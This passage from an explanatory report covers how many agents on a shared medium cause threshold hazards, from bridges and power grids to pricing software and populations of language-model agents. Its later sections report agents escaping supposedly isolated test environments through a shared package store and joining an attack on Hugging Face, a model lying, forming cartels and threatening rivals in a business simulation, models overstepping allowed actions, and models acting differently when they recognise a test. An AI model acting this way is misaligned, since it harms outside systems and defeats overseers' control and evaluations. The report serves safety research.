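The mechanism can fairly be called ordinary business. Human managers also learn that a price war hurts all the sellers, and German margins rose by about as much as earlier research had linked to coordination between petrol stations. Unlike the swaying of a bridge or a flash crash, the result is stable and suits the sellers. But customers pay higher prices, and this can happen without any owner intending it. The sellers can also lose profit. In 4 of Lee's 20 all-Gemini runs, every seller kept its opening price of 3.00, far above the monopoly price of 2.05,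 and earned less than half the competitive profit.

### Competition law

Competition law mostly targets agreements between firms. Clark and Ershov explain that in most countries a firm does not break this law by adopting pricing software on its own, even if prices then rise. Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, said in 2018 that the evidence did not yet justify changing the law. It suggested that, if better evidence emerged, the law could also cover the companies that supply the algorithms.

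American cases have focused on shared information. In 2022 and 2023, tenants and others brought more than 20 lawsuits against RealPage, whose software helps landlords set rents. The US Justice Department's case targeted the company's use of shared data. Law360's *Marathon, BP Accused Of Using Algorithm To Fix Gas Prices* describes a proposed class action in which drivers accuse fuel retailers of handing confidential data and pricing decisions to the software company Kalibrate. In May 2026, Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official, warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

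This approach would probably miss two stations that bought their software separately and shared only their posted prices. Clark and Ershov suggest that regulators test pricing algorithms in simulated markets before firms use them, and look for responses that punish price cuts. They also want a census of petrol stations' pricing software, because regulators do not know how many stations use it or whether competing stations use the same product.

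## Populations of language-model agents in experiments

The pricing experiments had two to five sellers. Other researchers have studied much larger groups of language-model agents in games where agents score points by matching each other's choices. The options are deliberately trivial, such as single letters, and none scores higher than the rest, so any preference the group develops must come from the agents and their interaction.

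### The naming game

In the *naming game*, two agents drawn at random each pick a word from the same short list, without seeing the other's pick. Both gain points if the words match and lose points if they differ. Each agent remembers only its own last few meetings and cannot observe the whole population. No reward depends on whether everyone agrees.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran this game with populations of 24 agents and a list of ten letters. Agents gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. Each agent's instructions included a record of its last five meetings but did not mention a population. The researchers tested four models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Meta's Llama. With every model, the agents settled on a single letter, and with three of the four they did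 so within about 15 rounds. Populations of up to 200 agents reached agreement about as quickly.

When choosing between two letters, Llama 3.1 agents repeated a letter after 99.4 per cent of matches with a partner and changed letters after 97.3 per cent of mismatches. A letter that becomes more common by chance therefore produces more matches, so more agents adopt it. This is positive feedback, although the agents influence each other directly, in pairs, rather than through a shared medium.

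### A preference that needs a history

Populations settled on some letters far more often than others, although all the letters earned the same points. To find out whether individual agents had favoured those letters from the start, Ashery and colleagues collected thousands of first choices from agents with empty memories. None of the four models showed a significant preference between Q and M in this test, but the populations did.

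The figures for Llama 3.1 show the preference emerging within three choices.

| Choice | What the agent remembers | Chance of choosing M |
|---|---|---|
| First | Nothing | 51% |
| Second | One meeting, averaged over the possible outcomes | 49% |
| Third | Two meetings, averaged over the most likely outcomes | 56% |

Much of the difference comes from agents that have failed twice. Agents that failed first with M and then with Q went back to M 85 per cent of the time, while those that failed in the opposite order went back to Q only 45 per cent of the time. As more agents chose M, those choosing it matched more often, and M's lead grew.

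The agents were unbiased when tested alone with an empty memory, but they already had a tendency to respond unevenly to experience. This tendency had no effect until they had some experience. Similarly, the walkers on the Millennium Bridge exerted no extra push while the deck was still.

### Larger groups, more certain outcomes

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), Flint, Aiello and colleagues examined how the number of agents affects the outcome. They used four models (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Alibaba's Qwen QwQ-32B) and eleven word pairs, such as "her" and "his", chosen because they tend to expose social bias.

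Running thousands of language-model agents is expensive, so the researchers recorded each model's probability of choosing each word after every possible memory, then simulated agents that drew their words from those probabilities. With two words and a memory of up to five meetings, there are 1,365 possible memories. In one check against real output from Phi-4, the probabilities differed significantly for 4 of 64 memories, about as many as expected by chance.

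Some populations of 24 agents strengthened a preference that single agents already had, some developed a preference where single agents had none, and some settled on the word that single agents disfavoured. For example, single agents of all four models treated "her" and "his" almost identically, but the Qwen and Phi-4 populations tended to settle on "her", and the GPT-4o and Llama populations on "his".

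As the populations grew, one word in each pair won a larger share of the runs. Above a certain size, which varied greatly, it won every run in which the population agreed.

| Model and word pair | Effect of population size |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, "short" and "tall" | The same word always won, even with only 2 agents |
| Llama 3.1, "straight" and "gay" | Single agents preferred "straight", but groups of 6 or more favoured "gay" |
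| GPT-4o, "White" and "African" | Single agents had no preference; "African" won 63, 72, 98 and then 100 per cent of runs at four increasing sizes |
| Qwen, "Black" and "White" | The outcome stayed uncertain up to about 10,000 agents |

Chance explains much of this pattern. A few lucky early matches can make either word win in a small population, but luck averages out in a large one, and a slight bias toward one word decides the result. For example, if each agent votes once between two words and has a 52 per cent chance of choosing the first, that word wins the majority 52 per cent of the time with one voter, about 58 per cent with 25, 66 per cent with 101 and 98 per cent with 2,501. The bias stays at two percentage points, while the random variation in the vote share shrinks with the square root of the number of voters.

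For very large populations, Flint and colleagues replaced the simulation with an equation:

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j).

Here x_k is the share of agents whose memory is in state k, and P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. The first term accounts for agents leaving state k and the second for agents entering it. Full agreement on a word is stable if a few stray choices die away rather than spread. For most models and word pairs, either agreement was stable on only one word, or it was stable on both but an inexperienced population always drifted towards the same one. For Llama with "less" and "more", agreement was stable on neither word, and large populations kept using both.

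A trial with two dozen agents could therefore produce a mixture of outcomes where a deployment of ten thousand would produce only one. Dividing the ten thousand into many separate small groups would keep some variety that a single connected population would lose.

### Critical mass

A population that has agreed on a word usually keeps it, because every meeting succeeds. Committed agents, which always use the same alternative word, can still overturn the convention if there are enough of them. The smallest share of committed agents that can do this is called the *critical mass*. A committed agent need not be hostile, since a program that nobody had updated would behave the same way.

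Experiments with people have put the critical mass at about 25 per cent. Ashery and colleagues found values from 2 per cent (one committed agent in a population of 48) to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on which of two letters was already in use. In Llama 3.1 populations, agreement on the weaker letter collapsed without any committed agents.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, measured how the critical mass changes with population size, using four fairly small models with downloadable weights. In small populations, the critical mass can vary from run to run by chance. As the population grows, it may rise or fall, depending on the model and the words, before it settles at a constant share. If that share is 10 per cent, overturning the convention in a population of 10,000 takes 1,000 committed agents. A trial with a few dozen agents could therefore overestimate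 or underestimate the critical mass in a large population. A convention's strength also depends on the challenger, since it can withstand one and give way to another.

The measured value can also depend on how long the researchers wait. Ashery and colleagues gave most of their populations 30 rounds to change, whereas the later study allowed 1,000. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) simulates agents that follow fixed rules and don't use a language model. In many of its set-ups, committed agents moving around a network eventually converted everyone, so the size of the minority mainly affected how long this took. That result may not hold for language models, because the 1,000-round study found some conventions that no share of committed agents could establish.

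### When large groups stop agreeing

*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) describes an experiment in which agents can see the whole population, unlike agents in the naming game. The agents start evenly split between two meaningless opinions. At each step, one agent receives a list of all the others with their current opinions and chooses which opinion to support. The list acts as a shared medium because each choice can change what the next agent reads.

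Let m be the lead of one opinion as a share of the group, so that a split of 60 to 40 gives m = 0.2. For most models, the probability that an agent chooses that opinion is close to

P(m) = [tanh(βm) + 1] / 2,

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The researchers call β the majority force. An agent with β = 0 chooses at random, and one with a very large β always follows the majority.

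When the group is almost evenly split, tanh(βm) is close to βm, so each new round of choices multiplies the lead by about β. The threshold is therefore β = 1. Below it, a small lead dies away. Above it, the lead grows, as sway does on a bridge with too many walkers. The table tracks 100 agents that start split 60 to 40 and, for simplicity, all choose at once.

| Times everyone has chosen again | Agents holding the leading opinion, β = 0.8 | Agents holding the leading opinion, β = 2 |
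|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 58 | 69 |
| 2 | 56 | 82 |
| 3 | 55 | 93 |
| 4 | 54 | 97 |
| Eventually | 50 | 98 |

Even at β = 2 the group stops just short of full agreement, because a few agents keep straying. It becomes unanimous only when, by chance, none of them strays, which happens less often in larger groups. De Marzo and colleagues calculate that full agreement comes quickly only if β is above about half the natural logarithm of the group's size. That threshold is 2.0 for 50 agents, 2.3 for 100 and 3.5 for 1,000.

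For most models, β also fell as the list of opinions grew longer. Groups stopped reaching full agreement at about 30 agents with Llama 3, 80 with GPT-4o and 1,000 with GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no such limit up to 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. Beyond the limit, the time needed to agree grows exponentially with group size, so in practice the group never becomes unanimous. When 150 Llama 3 agents had to split up each time they disagreed, they broke into smaller and smaller groups until each was small enough to agree.

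### Whether the limit is social

De Marzo and colleagues compared the limit they found on the size of model groups to the one on human groups, which tend to lose cohesion above a couple of hundred members. They doubted that the models' limit came from poor counting, because models that could not follow a majority of 20 agents could still pick out the more common letter in a list of 501.

In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) traces the limit to how the agents read the list. The models he tested always followed a strong majority of 75 to 25 per cent, however long the list, but some responded more weakly to a narrow majority as the list grew. When he added the totals for each opinion to GPT-4o's instructions, β stopped falling and the limit disappeared. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had no limit even without the totals.

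The two sets of tests are consistent if a model can count a long list when asked to but does not do so reliably when asked for its own opinion. GPT-4o behaved this way in a further test, where it identified the more common opinion equally well at every list length. Itkin's addition also made the instructions slightly longer and the majority more prominent, and he did not test those effects separately.

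The numerical limits remain rough. Itkin puts GPT-4o's limit at about 900 agents, more than ten times the earlier figure. This is partly because the earlier limit was for full agreement, while his is the size at which β falls to 1 and even a lasting majority becomes impossible. For DeepSeek's chat model, β stayed near 1.9 at every size he tested, which is enough for a lasting majority of about 97 per cent in a group of any size but too low for quick unanimity above about 45 agents.

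If the reading explanation is right, the limit offers little protection against unwanted agreement, because a message board that displayed vote totals would remove it. Newer models may not have the limit anyway.

### Dangers in small groups and in large ones

A larger population usually makes the outcome of the naming game more certain, but in the opinion game a larger group of the same agents may be unable to agree. An important difference is that agents in the naming game meet one partner at a time, while agents in the opinion game must each consider the whole group.

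Whether a small or a large group is more dangerous depends on whether agreement is wanted. Agents that need a common rule, such as who may edit a file, are safer in a group small enough to settle on one. If the danger is that trading agents might all decide to sell, a group too large to agree is safer. A test with two agents would not reveal a hidden preference like Llama's reversal at six agents.

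In these experiments, no agent did anything harmful by itself. In *WolfSociety*, Zhang, Lu-Liang and colleagues (2026) instead studied a simulated market in which some agents deliberately spread false information to push up a price. They counted a run as a failure if the false information spread widely and the market was badly disrupted. Failure was rare with few harmful agents and became common over a narrow range as their number increased.

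In a society of 100 agents, half the runs failed when 4.7 per cent of the agents, or about five, were harmful. With 2,000 agents, half the runs failed at 2.2 per cent, or about 44. The larger society therefore took more harmful agents to fail, but fewer than the 94 that a constant share would require. This hazard also has a threshold, but harmful agents cause it, and an inspector could find and remove them.

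### How far the experiments carry over

These experiments are evidence that a group can acquire a tendency its members did not show before they interacted, and that the number of agents affects that tendency. However, they use toy tasks and do not measure the chance of harm. A preference for the letter M among 24 programs hurts nobody, and the experiments have no physical medium that can break. The German petrol stations are better evidence of harm because their customers paid real money, though their software was not a language model.

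The wording of the prompt can also affect how models behave. When De Marzo and colleagues tried five versions of their prompt, GPT-4 Turbo behaved much the same with all five, but two versions gave Llama 3 a very different response curve, and one changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's somewhat. In the naming game, the prompt described a game with a single partner and asked the model to choose on behalf of "Player 1". The inputs to real agents would often show that they were dealing with many others. Shymanski and colleagues prefer simple rule-based models partly because language models still behave inconsistently in social simulations.

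The naming-game results come from models released between 2023 and 2025, all well behind current ones, and Itkin's tests suggest that at least one finding has already changed, so the particular numbers are a poor guide to today's systems. The dependence on group size is more likely to last, since it appeared in all four models in the 2025 study and results from ordinary statistical averaging. That study and the critical-mass experiments also used copies of a single model in each population, which may make agreement easier than in a mixed one.

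### Open agent networks in 2026

Moltbook, a discussion forum for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. It reported more than 1.5 million sign-ups by 2 February, according to *Let There Be Claws* (2026). *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) analyses 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents and finds many of the statistical patterns seen in human forums. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that the agents responded strongly to social rewards, converged on each community's norms and enforced them.

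It is less clear whether the agents were really interacting. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) raises the possibility that the forum may have superficially imitated human discussion, without sustained exchange. There were also doubts about how many accounts were agents acting without human direction. A language model trained on human forums could reproduce their patterns without any influence from other agents, so those patterns are weak evidence that the agents affected one another.

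Two incidents that year are more informative, because the agents were working on other tasks and nobody had built them a forum. Between 24 May and 2 July, agents in an OpenAI evaluation added thousands of pages to a public German wiki for software developers. In *The Mechanics of a Swarm*, Lütje (2026) reconstructed the episode from 14,591 saved edits and estimated that it involved about 876 separate runs. The agents converged on common formats for their reports within a day. When a moderator began deleting pages in alphabetical order, agents made backup copies whose names began with "ZZZ" (*The Crowd in the Machine*, 2026).

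The shared formats look like conventions from the naming game, but the agents may have invented them independently because they all had similar instructions. Solar inverters with the same setting likewise switch off together without communicating. Lütje checked whether newcomers had opened pages containing one common marker before they used it themselves. About 40 per cent of those who adopted the marker had opened such pages, compared with 32 per cent of those who did not adopt it. He first read this as evidence that the marker spread from agent to agent, then withdrew that reading because other explanations fit equally well. He also found no robust link between coordination and progress on the task.

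The second incident, in July, did more harm. Agents in OpenAI test environments that were supposed to be isolated from each other found traces of other agents in a shared store of software packages and turned the store into a message board. An investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board within a week, according to *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026). About 700 of them took part in an attack on the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents developed conventions for replies, ownership and vetoes, though *The Crowd in the Machine* cautions that nobody has established how consistently the agents followed these conventions.

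According to OpenAI's report, which Lütje summarises, this kind of communication usually began with agents storing notes for their own use. Such notes are harmless in a private store, but in a shared one other agents can read them as messages. Only the first stage of the incident fits the definition of individually benign behaviour, because the attack was harmful in itself. Neither incident can be used to identify a critical number of agents, because nobody repeated either one with fewer agents.

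Abrahamsson and colleagues tested the first stage under controlled conditions. Four agents received short arithmetic tasks and a store, which the instructions described as a place to save intermediate work. Two of the tasks were halves of one problem. One agent had to add the digits of 861298, which gives 34, and another the digits of 659838, which gives 39. Both then had to report the product of the two sums, 1,326, although neither had the other's number. The instructions did not mention other agents.

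Agents using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read each other's entries in all 50 trials when their instructions included the words "check your workspace again before submitting". Without those words, they did so in only 1 trial of 50, because they looked at the store once, while it was still empty, and did not return. A second team member rebuilt the experiment independently and got the same two figures. An ordinary reminder to check one's work thus largely determined whether the agents became coupled. When the researchers gave each agent a private store and changed nothing else, the number of trials in which both agents found the right answer fell to zero in both versions, from 49 of 50 in one and 47 of 50 in the other. The researchers recommend keeping agents' stores separate and logging any that must be shared.

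## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In each of the eight cases, many agents acted on one medium and together had an effect that no single agent could have had. But the influence between them did not always pass through the medium, so the remedies differ.

| Case | Medium | What each agent does | What carries the coupling | What sets the threshold | Warning before harm | Remedy that worked |
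|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers on suspension bridges | Bridge deck | Marches | A tune or drill, and partly the deck | Strength of the weakest part; no critical number | Bouncing or swaying, with the men already on the deck | Breaking step, if done before the deck moves |
| Jumping crowds | Stand or floor | Jumps to a beat | Music, drums or chants | Strength of the structure, and its natural frequency compared with the beat | Shaking, sometimes cracks | A floating floor under an exercise class |
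| Walkers on the Millennium Bridge | Bridge deck | Keeps its balance | The deck's sideways motion | Walkers' combined feedback compared with damping | None visible below the threshold, then growing sway | Dampers |
| Traffic jams | Lane of traffic | Follows the car in front | Speed and distance of that car | Density, and how quickly drivers correct their speed | Dips in speed that grow from car to car | A few cars driven steadily |
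| Flash crashes | Market price and order book | Trades within its own limits | Price and trading volume | Selling compared with what buyers can absorb | A thinning order book | A five-second pause, probably |
| Power grid | Frequency or voltage | Switches off at a set limit | The frequency or voltage itself | Power behind one setting compared with the reserve | None in normal running, but visible in a list of settings | Staggered or graded settings |
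| Pricing algorithms | Posted prices | Learns which prices pay | Rivals' prices | Share of local sellers using the software | Margins that rise after about a year | None shown yet |
| Language-model agents | Messages or shared files | Responds to others' choices | Meetings in pairs, or shared text | Conformity, bias and sometimes group size | None in an agent without a history | Private stores, in one experiment |

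The evidence for these remedies is uneven. Dampers stopped the sway in London, and cars driven at a steady speed have damped waves in real traffic, but the evidence for the trading pause comes from a single afternoon.

### Five mechanisms

One way to sort the cases is by whether the agents would act the same way if the medium could not move. Soldiers would still march in step on solid ground, and fans would still jump to the drum on solid rock, because their beat comes from outside the medium. The London walkers would not give their extra sideways push on a fixed deck, because that push is feedback from the deck's motion, and it cancels the bridge's damping.

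In traffic, drivers respond to the car ahead, not to a signal that reaches them all. A slowdown grows as it passes from each car to the one behind, so its final size depends on the length of the line as well as on how drivers respond.

Solar inverters with the old German setting followed identical rules and responded to a common trigger. Part of the flash crash was similar, since traders with similar limits withdrew as prices fell. But the crash also involved feedback, because the fund's program sold faster as trading volume rose.

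Pricing programs and language-model agents adjust to each other's earlier choices. Their behaviour depends on their shared history, so it may not appear in a newly started agent.

Belykh and colleagues make a similar distinction. Some crowds synchronize by following a conductor, some synchronize without one, and some don't need to synchronize because each member's response strengthens a rhythm the medium already has. They suggest that this third kind might also explain the faint tones that ears emit and economic boom-and-bust cycles, but they do not test either idea.

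Much of the coordination among marching soldiers and concert crowds comes from a tune or a loudspeaker and never passes through the structure. Popular accounts often present these cases and the Millennium Bridge as examples of one effect, but that grouping is loose. Turning off the music can calm a grandstand, but the walkers on the Millennium Bridge had no music. Angers falls somewhere in between. Belykh and colleagues list it among swaying bridges and quote a report that the bridge's movement "involuntarily gave the soldier a certain cadence". If that is right, some of the coupling there passed through the deck.

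### Do numbers alone set the threshold?

Every threshold in the table depends on more than the number of agents. Arup's engineers explained in Ingenia that the critical number of pedestrians for a footbridge depends on the bridge's mass, frequency and damping, so a crowd that is safe on one bridge may be dangerous on another.

A larger number of agents does not always have a larger effect. *Crowd–Structure Interaction on Building Floors for Event Use* (2026) describes tests in which groups of 12 to 97 students jumped to a metronome on a purpose-built floor. When the researchers removed the floor's dampers and set the beat near resonance, smaller groups sometimes shook the floor more than larger ones. The researchers attributed this to the strong interaction between the motion of the floor and that of the jumpers.

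Language-model agents provide a clearer counterexample. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, ran groups of 50 agents in which each agent saw everyone else's opinion and then chose between two. They extended the formula from the earlier opinion game:

P(m) = [tanh(β(m + h)) + 1] / 2.

As before, m is the lead of one opinion and β is the agents' tendency to follow the majority. The new term, h, is the agents' own bias towards one opinion. A large group can get stuck on the opinion its members are biased against if β is above 1 and the size of h is below

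s − artanh(s) ÷ β, where s = √(1 − 1/β),

and artanh is the inverse of tanh. The limit is about 0.27 for β = 2 and 0.43 for β = 3. The number of agents does not appear in this condition, although a small group is more likely to escape by chance.

The researchers then added stubborn agents, which never changed their opinion, and later removed them. With Google's Gemma 3 27B model, 35 stubborn agents changed the opinion of a group of 50 on a question about gender, and the group kept its new opinion after they left. On a question about renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. The paper calls the first group misaligned, but the term means only that the group held the opposite of the opinion it would have reached from an even split.

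A critical number therefore applies only to particular agents in a particular medium. It is still useful when both stay the same, as they roughly did when Arup added its employees to the bridge in groups.

### When variety helps

Variety clearly helps on a power grid. ENTSO-E's *Assessment of the System Security with Respect to Disconnection Rules* (2012) reports that Spain did not have Germany's problem. Its renewable plants above 10 megawatts disconnected at several frequencies, and smaller ones stayed connected up to 51 Hz. When the danger is many agents doing the same thing at once, differences between them spread their actions out.

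Variety among walkers protects a bridge much less. In Belykh and colleagues' 2021 simulations, walkers who differed from one another still made the deck unstable, because the number of walkers needed to do this depends on their average effect, not on how much individuals vary.

Variety among walkers matters much more if synchronisation causes the sway. In the older synchronisation models, differences in walking pace keep a small crowd from falling into step. Belykh and colleagues noted in their 2017 paper that these models have no threshold crowd size when the walkers are identical, so even a very small crowd would start the bridge wobbling.

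Whether variety among agents helps depends on whether the harm comes from agents acting at the same moment or from their average response. In traffic, a steady car helps because it damps the wave. A driver who overreacted to every slowdown would also add variety, but would make the jam worse. In one set of simulated markets, two Claude and two Gemini sellers together kept prices higher than four Claude or four Gemini sellers did.

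### Does a warning come first?

A warning helps only if people have time to respond and their response reduces the danger. The sway of the Millennium Bridge was a warning that people could act on. The deck at Angers also moved before it fell, but the soldiers were already on it, and the rust in the cables was hidden.

Sometimes the main danger is how people respond to the hazard. Belykh and colleagues' list of swaying bridges includes one in Cambodia that held more than 7,000 people during a festival in 2010. The bridge's movement caused a panic, and hundreds died in the stampede.

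People in a jumping crowd may barely notice the vibration that should warn them. In the floor tests, people standing still began to feel discomfort at a peak acceleration of about 1.5 metres per second squared. When everyone was jumping, they kept going at 3 to 4 metres per second squared, although the panic threshold in design guides is about 3.

On the grid, ENTSO-E warned that unsuitable settings can stay hidden until a severe disturbance. In one such disturbance, in November 2006, wind farms disconnected and reconnected around 50.2 Hz and brought some areas close to collapse. Germany did not change its rule for new solar systems until 2011. ENTSO-E judged in 2012 that the same event would have caused a total blackout with the solar capacity installed by then.

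### The crowds nobody remembers

These eight cases are well known because something went wrong or researchers found something striking. Far more crowds cross bridges, trade stocks and use the same power lines without incident, and hardly anyone writes about them. Belykh and colleagues list about thirty bridges that swayed, but no one has a matching list of bridges that carried similar crowds and stayed still, so we can't tell how often such crowds make a bridge sway.

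An 1850 report on Dickens Journals Online mentions the hussars who crossed safely at Angers, but probably only because the bridge collapsed under the infantry who followed. One disaster can also outweigh many years of safe use. According to Musée du Génie's *La catastrophe du pont de Basse-Chaîne*, Angers and two earlier accidents in England put builders off suspension bridges for decades.

Near misses also go unnoticed, which makes a hazard look rarer than it is. On 13 December 2011, the frequency of the European grid rose from 50.05 to 50.16 Hz in half an hour, just short of the level at which many German solar panels were set to switch off. It was nearly midnight, so no solar panels were running and nothing happened. ENTSO-E could not rule out a similar rise in daylight.

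Selection can affect theories as well as the list of cases. In *Experimental identification of the behaviour of and lateral forces from freely-walking pedestrians*, Bocian, Macdonald and colleagues (2015) object that many models of walkers simply match Arup's results from the London bridge. Such models may work poorly for a different bridge or crowd.

Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing what to test before they know the outcome. De Marzo and colleagues tested nine language models on 100 pairs of opinions and counted both the combinations in which a group could get stuck and those in which it could not. A group could get stuck in just over 60 per cent of combinations for Gemma, 60 per cent for Gemini and 30 per cent for ChatGPT. These are not failure rates for deployed agents, because the researchers picked the opinions, but they are shares of a known total. There is no such total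 for the eight cases, so they can show how a hazard arises but not how often populations of agents produce one.

### Crowds that make things steadier

Adding agents often reduces risk. If N agents each make an independent error of typical size 1, the typical error of their average is 1/√N, which is 0.1 for 100 agents and 0.01 for 10,000. The average of many independent guesses can therefore be much more accurate than one guess.

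The benefit depends heavily on independence. If any two agents' errors have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of the average becomes

√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N).

With a correlation of only 0.01 between agents, the error is 0.14 for 100 agents and 0.10 for 10,000, and adding more agents cannot bring it below 0.10. Someone comparing two of these agents would hardly notice so weak a correlation.

Even people who try to act together can partly cancel each other out. In the metronome tests, the part of the load at twice the jumping rate was 1.15 × N^(−0.53) body weights per person, so the group's total grew roughly as the square root of N, as it would if the jumpers' timing were random. For 97 people, this formula gives a total of about 10 body weights, compared with 112 if they jumped in perfect time. The older British formula, for groups of up to 64 people, would give about 30. It may therefore overstate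 this part of the load, though the new tests involved only one group of students.

People who stand still can protect a structure by damping its vibrations. Forty people standing on a test floor raised its damping from about 0.3 to 3.3 per cent of critical. Jumping added no significant damping and could shake the floor.

Walkers can also add damping to a bridge, at some combinations of walking pace and bridge frequency. Walkers who fall into step with the deck may even time their steps so that they absorb energy from its swing, though Belykh and colleagues warn designers not to rely on this. Very dense crowding also partly limits the hazard, because above about 1.8 people per square metre, walking becomes difficult and the sideways forces fall. Arup still designed the London dampers for two people per square metre, more than the 1.3 to 1.5 at the opening-day peak.

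The German inverters went from destabilising the grid to stabilising it when their response became graded. Each additional inverter now helps to correct a power surplus, whereas under the old rule it increased the amount of power the grid could lose at once.

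## What tests of a single AI model can and cannot show

Before a company releases an AI model, the population of agents that will run on it doesn't exist, so the company can test only the model or small teams of its copies. Whether a test can reveal a threshold hazard depends largely on what happens around the model during the test.

### What developers test before release

Developers publish their test results in a *system card*, a report that accompanies a new model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews Anthropic's card for its November models section by section. The tests cover biological threats, hacking, autonomous work, responses to harmful requests, influence campaigns and *prompt injection* (hostile instructions in text that an agent reads). Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, released in September, gave more undesirable responses to single harmful requests than recent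 Claude models did, but performed about the same as Mythos 5 in longer conversations.

Few of these tests have models interact. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson describes searching system cards for multi-agent tests in August 2026. He found only some basic capability tests in the Claude Opus 5 card and Vending Bench Arena, in which agents run competing vending-machine businesses. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic lists managing several agents as a skill, alongside coding and mathematics, rather than as a safety question. In Vending Bench Arena, Claude lied to other agents, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to training in business and in resisting hostile agents, and it disappeared when Anthropic left that training out for Opus 4.8.

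After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what it is allowed to do. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48 per cent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. That is a large improvement in the behaviour that started the attack. But a model that scores zero may still fail on rare occasions, and at least one failure becomes more likely as more copies run. A model that goes too far once in a thousand attempts would have a 74 per cent chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. If 1,200 copies of it then made one attempt each, there would be a 70 per cent chance that at least one went too far. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board in July, and one agent can be enough to start such a board.

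Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. In an automated audit, this recognition shaped a choice in 43 per cent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1, according to figures from the Mythos 5.2 card cited in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). In the post, cheema complains that Anthropic gives little idea of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

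### Still, moving and population tests

In a *still test*, one agent acts in a medium that nothing else disturbs. In a *moving test*, the tester makes the medium move and measures how one agent responds. In a *population test*, many agents share a medium, and the tester adds more until the behaviour of the whole system changes.

| Test | On a footbridge | With AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Still | One person walks on firm ground | One agent works with an empty message store |
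| Moving | One person walks on a treadmill that shakes from side to side | One agent works with a store in which the tester has planted messages |
| Population | Employees join a crowd on the bridge in groups | Larger and larger teams share one store |

A test of a Millennium Bridge walker on a still surface would show no extra sideways push, however many times it was repeated. A test on a moving surface measures g, the amount by which each walker reduces the bridge's damping. An engineer who also knows d, the damping of the empty bridge, can divide d by g to get the critical number of walkers without assembling a crowd.

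Under Arup's force law, the bridge should start to sway at 195 walkers using one published estimate of its damping when empty, and at 73 using another. It actually started to sway at about 165. Both calculations treat the walkers identically, so a good measurement of the agent is of limited use without an equally good model of the medium.

Arup obtained its constant from a crowd on the bridge, so this example shows how the method works but is not a prediction from tests of one person. The cruise-control tests come closer to such a prediction. Gunter and colleagues used measurements of one car following another to predict how much a slowdown would grow along a line of cars, and their prediction was only somewhat too low.

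A population test requires no theory of the medium and can reveal couplings that nobody thought of. It also costs the most to run, may cause the harm it is meant to detect, and shows only what happens in the medium tested.

### Predicting a thousand agents from one

Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, ran a moving test on a language model and checked the prediction against whole populations. They asked Mistral 7B, a small open model, to act as a social media user who wants to maximise engagement. In each query, they gave the agent the text of a political post, told it that m of the k accounts it followed supported the post, and asked whether it would share the post. They repeated the query 200 times for each combination of m and k, using 147 values of k up to 155. The agent's response, f(m, k), is the share of "yes" answers.

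How often the agent shared a post depended on more than the fraction of its contacts who had shared it. With 2 sharers among 10 contacts, the agent shared at most 1 per cent of the time. With 20 sharers among 100 contacts, the same fraction, it shared between 20 and 94 per cent of the time, depending on the post.

In the simulated network, an agent decides again each time another of its contacts shares. The chance that it has shared by the time m contacts have done so is therefore one minus the chance that it declined every time:

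F(m, k) = 1 − [1 − f(1, k)] × [1 − f(2, k)] × … × [1 − f(m, k)].

If the chances at one, two and three sharing contacts were 10, 20 and 40 per cent, for example, the combined chance would be 57 per cent. The spread through the network then follows from

q = ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀) Σ q_k A(k, q).

Here q is the probability that a given contact ends up sharing, and ρ₀ is the fraction of agents that share at the start. q_k is the probability that a contact has k contacts of its own. A(k, q) is the chance that such a contact shares, averaged over the number of its other k − 1 contacts that share. Starting with q at zero and recalculating it until it stops changing gives the final spread.

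To illustrate the threshold, suppose every agent has three contacts. An agent that shares a post it got from one contact can then influence the other two. When one of three contacts had shared the post "Everybody should have the right to own a gun", the model shared it 82 per cent of the time, so each new sharer would produce about 1.64 more and the post would spread widely. The model shared the other three posts at most 23 per cent of the time, giving at most 0.46 new sharers per sharer, so those posts would die out unless many agents shared them at the start.

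Baumann and Starnini compared their predictions with simulations in which the language model made every decision for 1,000 agents. They used two networks with random links, one sparse and one denser, and a third with a few highly connected hubs. They ran 100 simulations for each combination of post, network and starting fraction. The predictions closely matched the simulations, including the starting fraction at which a post suddenly reached at least half the agents. On the network with hubs, that fraction ranged from about 6 to 15 per cent, depending on the post. The predictions were least accurate for a post about defunding the police and, to a lesser extent, one about limiting migration. Both spread slightly earlier than predicted, so a safety test that relied on the predictions would slightly underestimate the risk from these posts.

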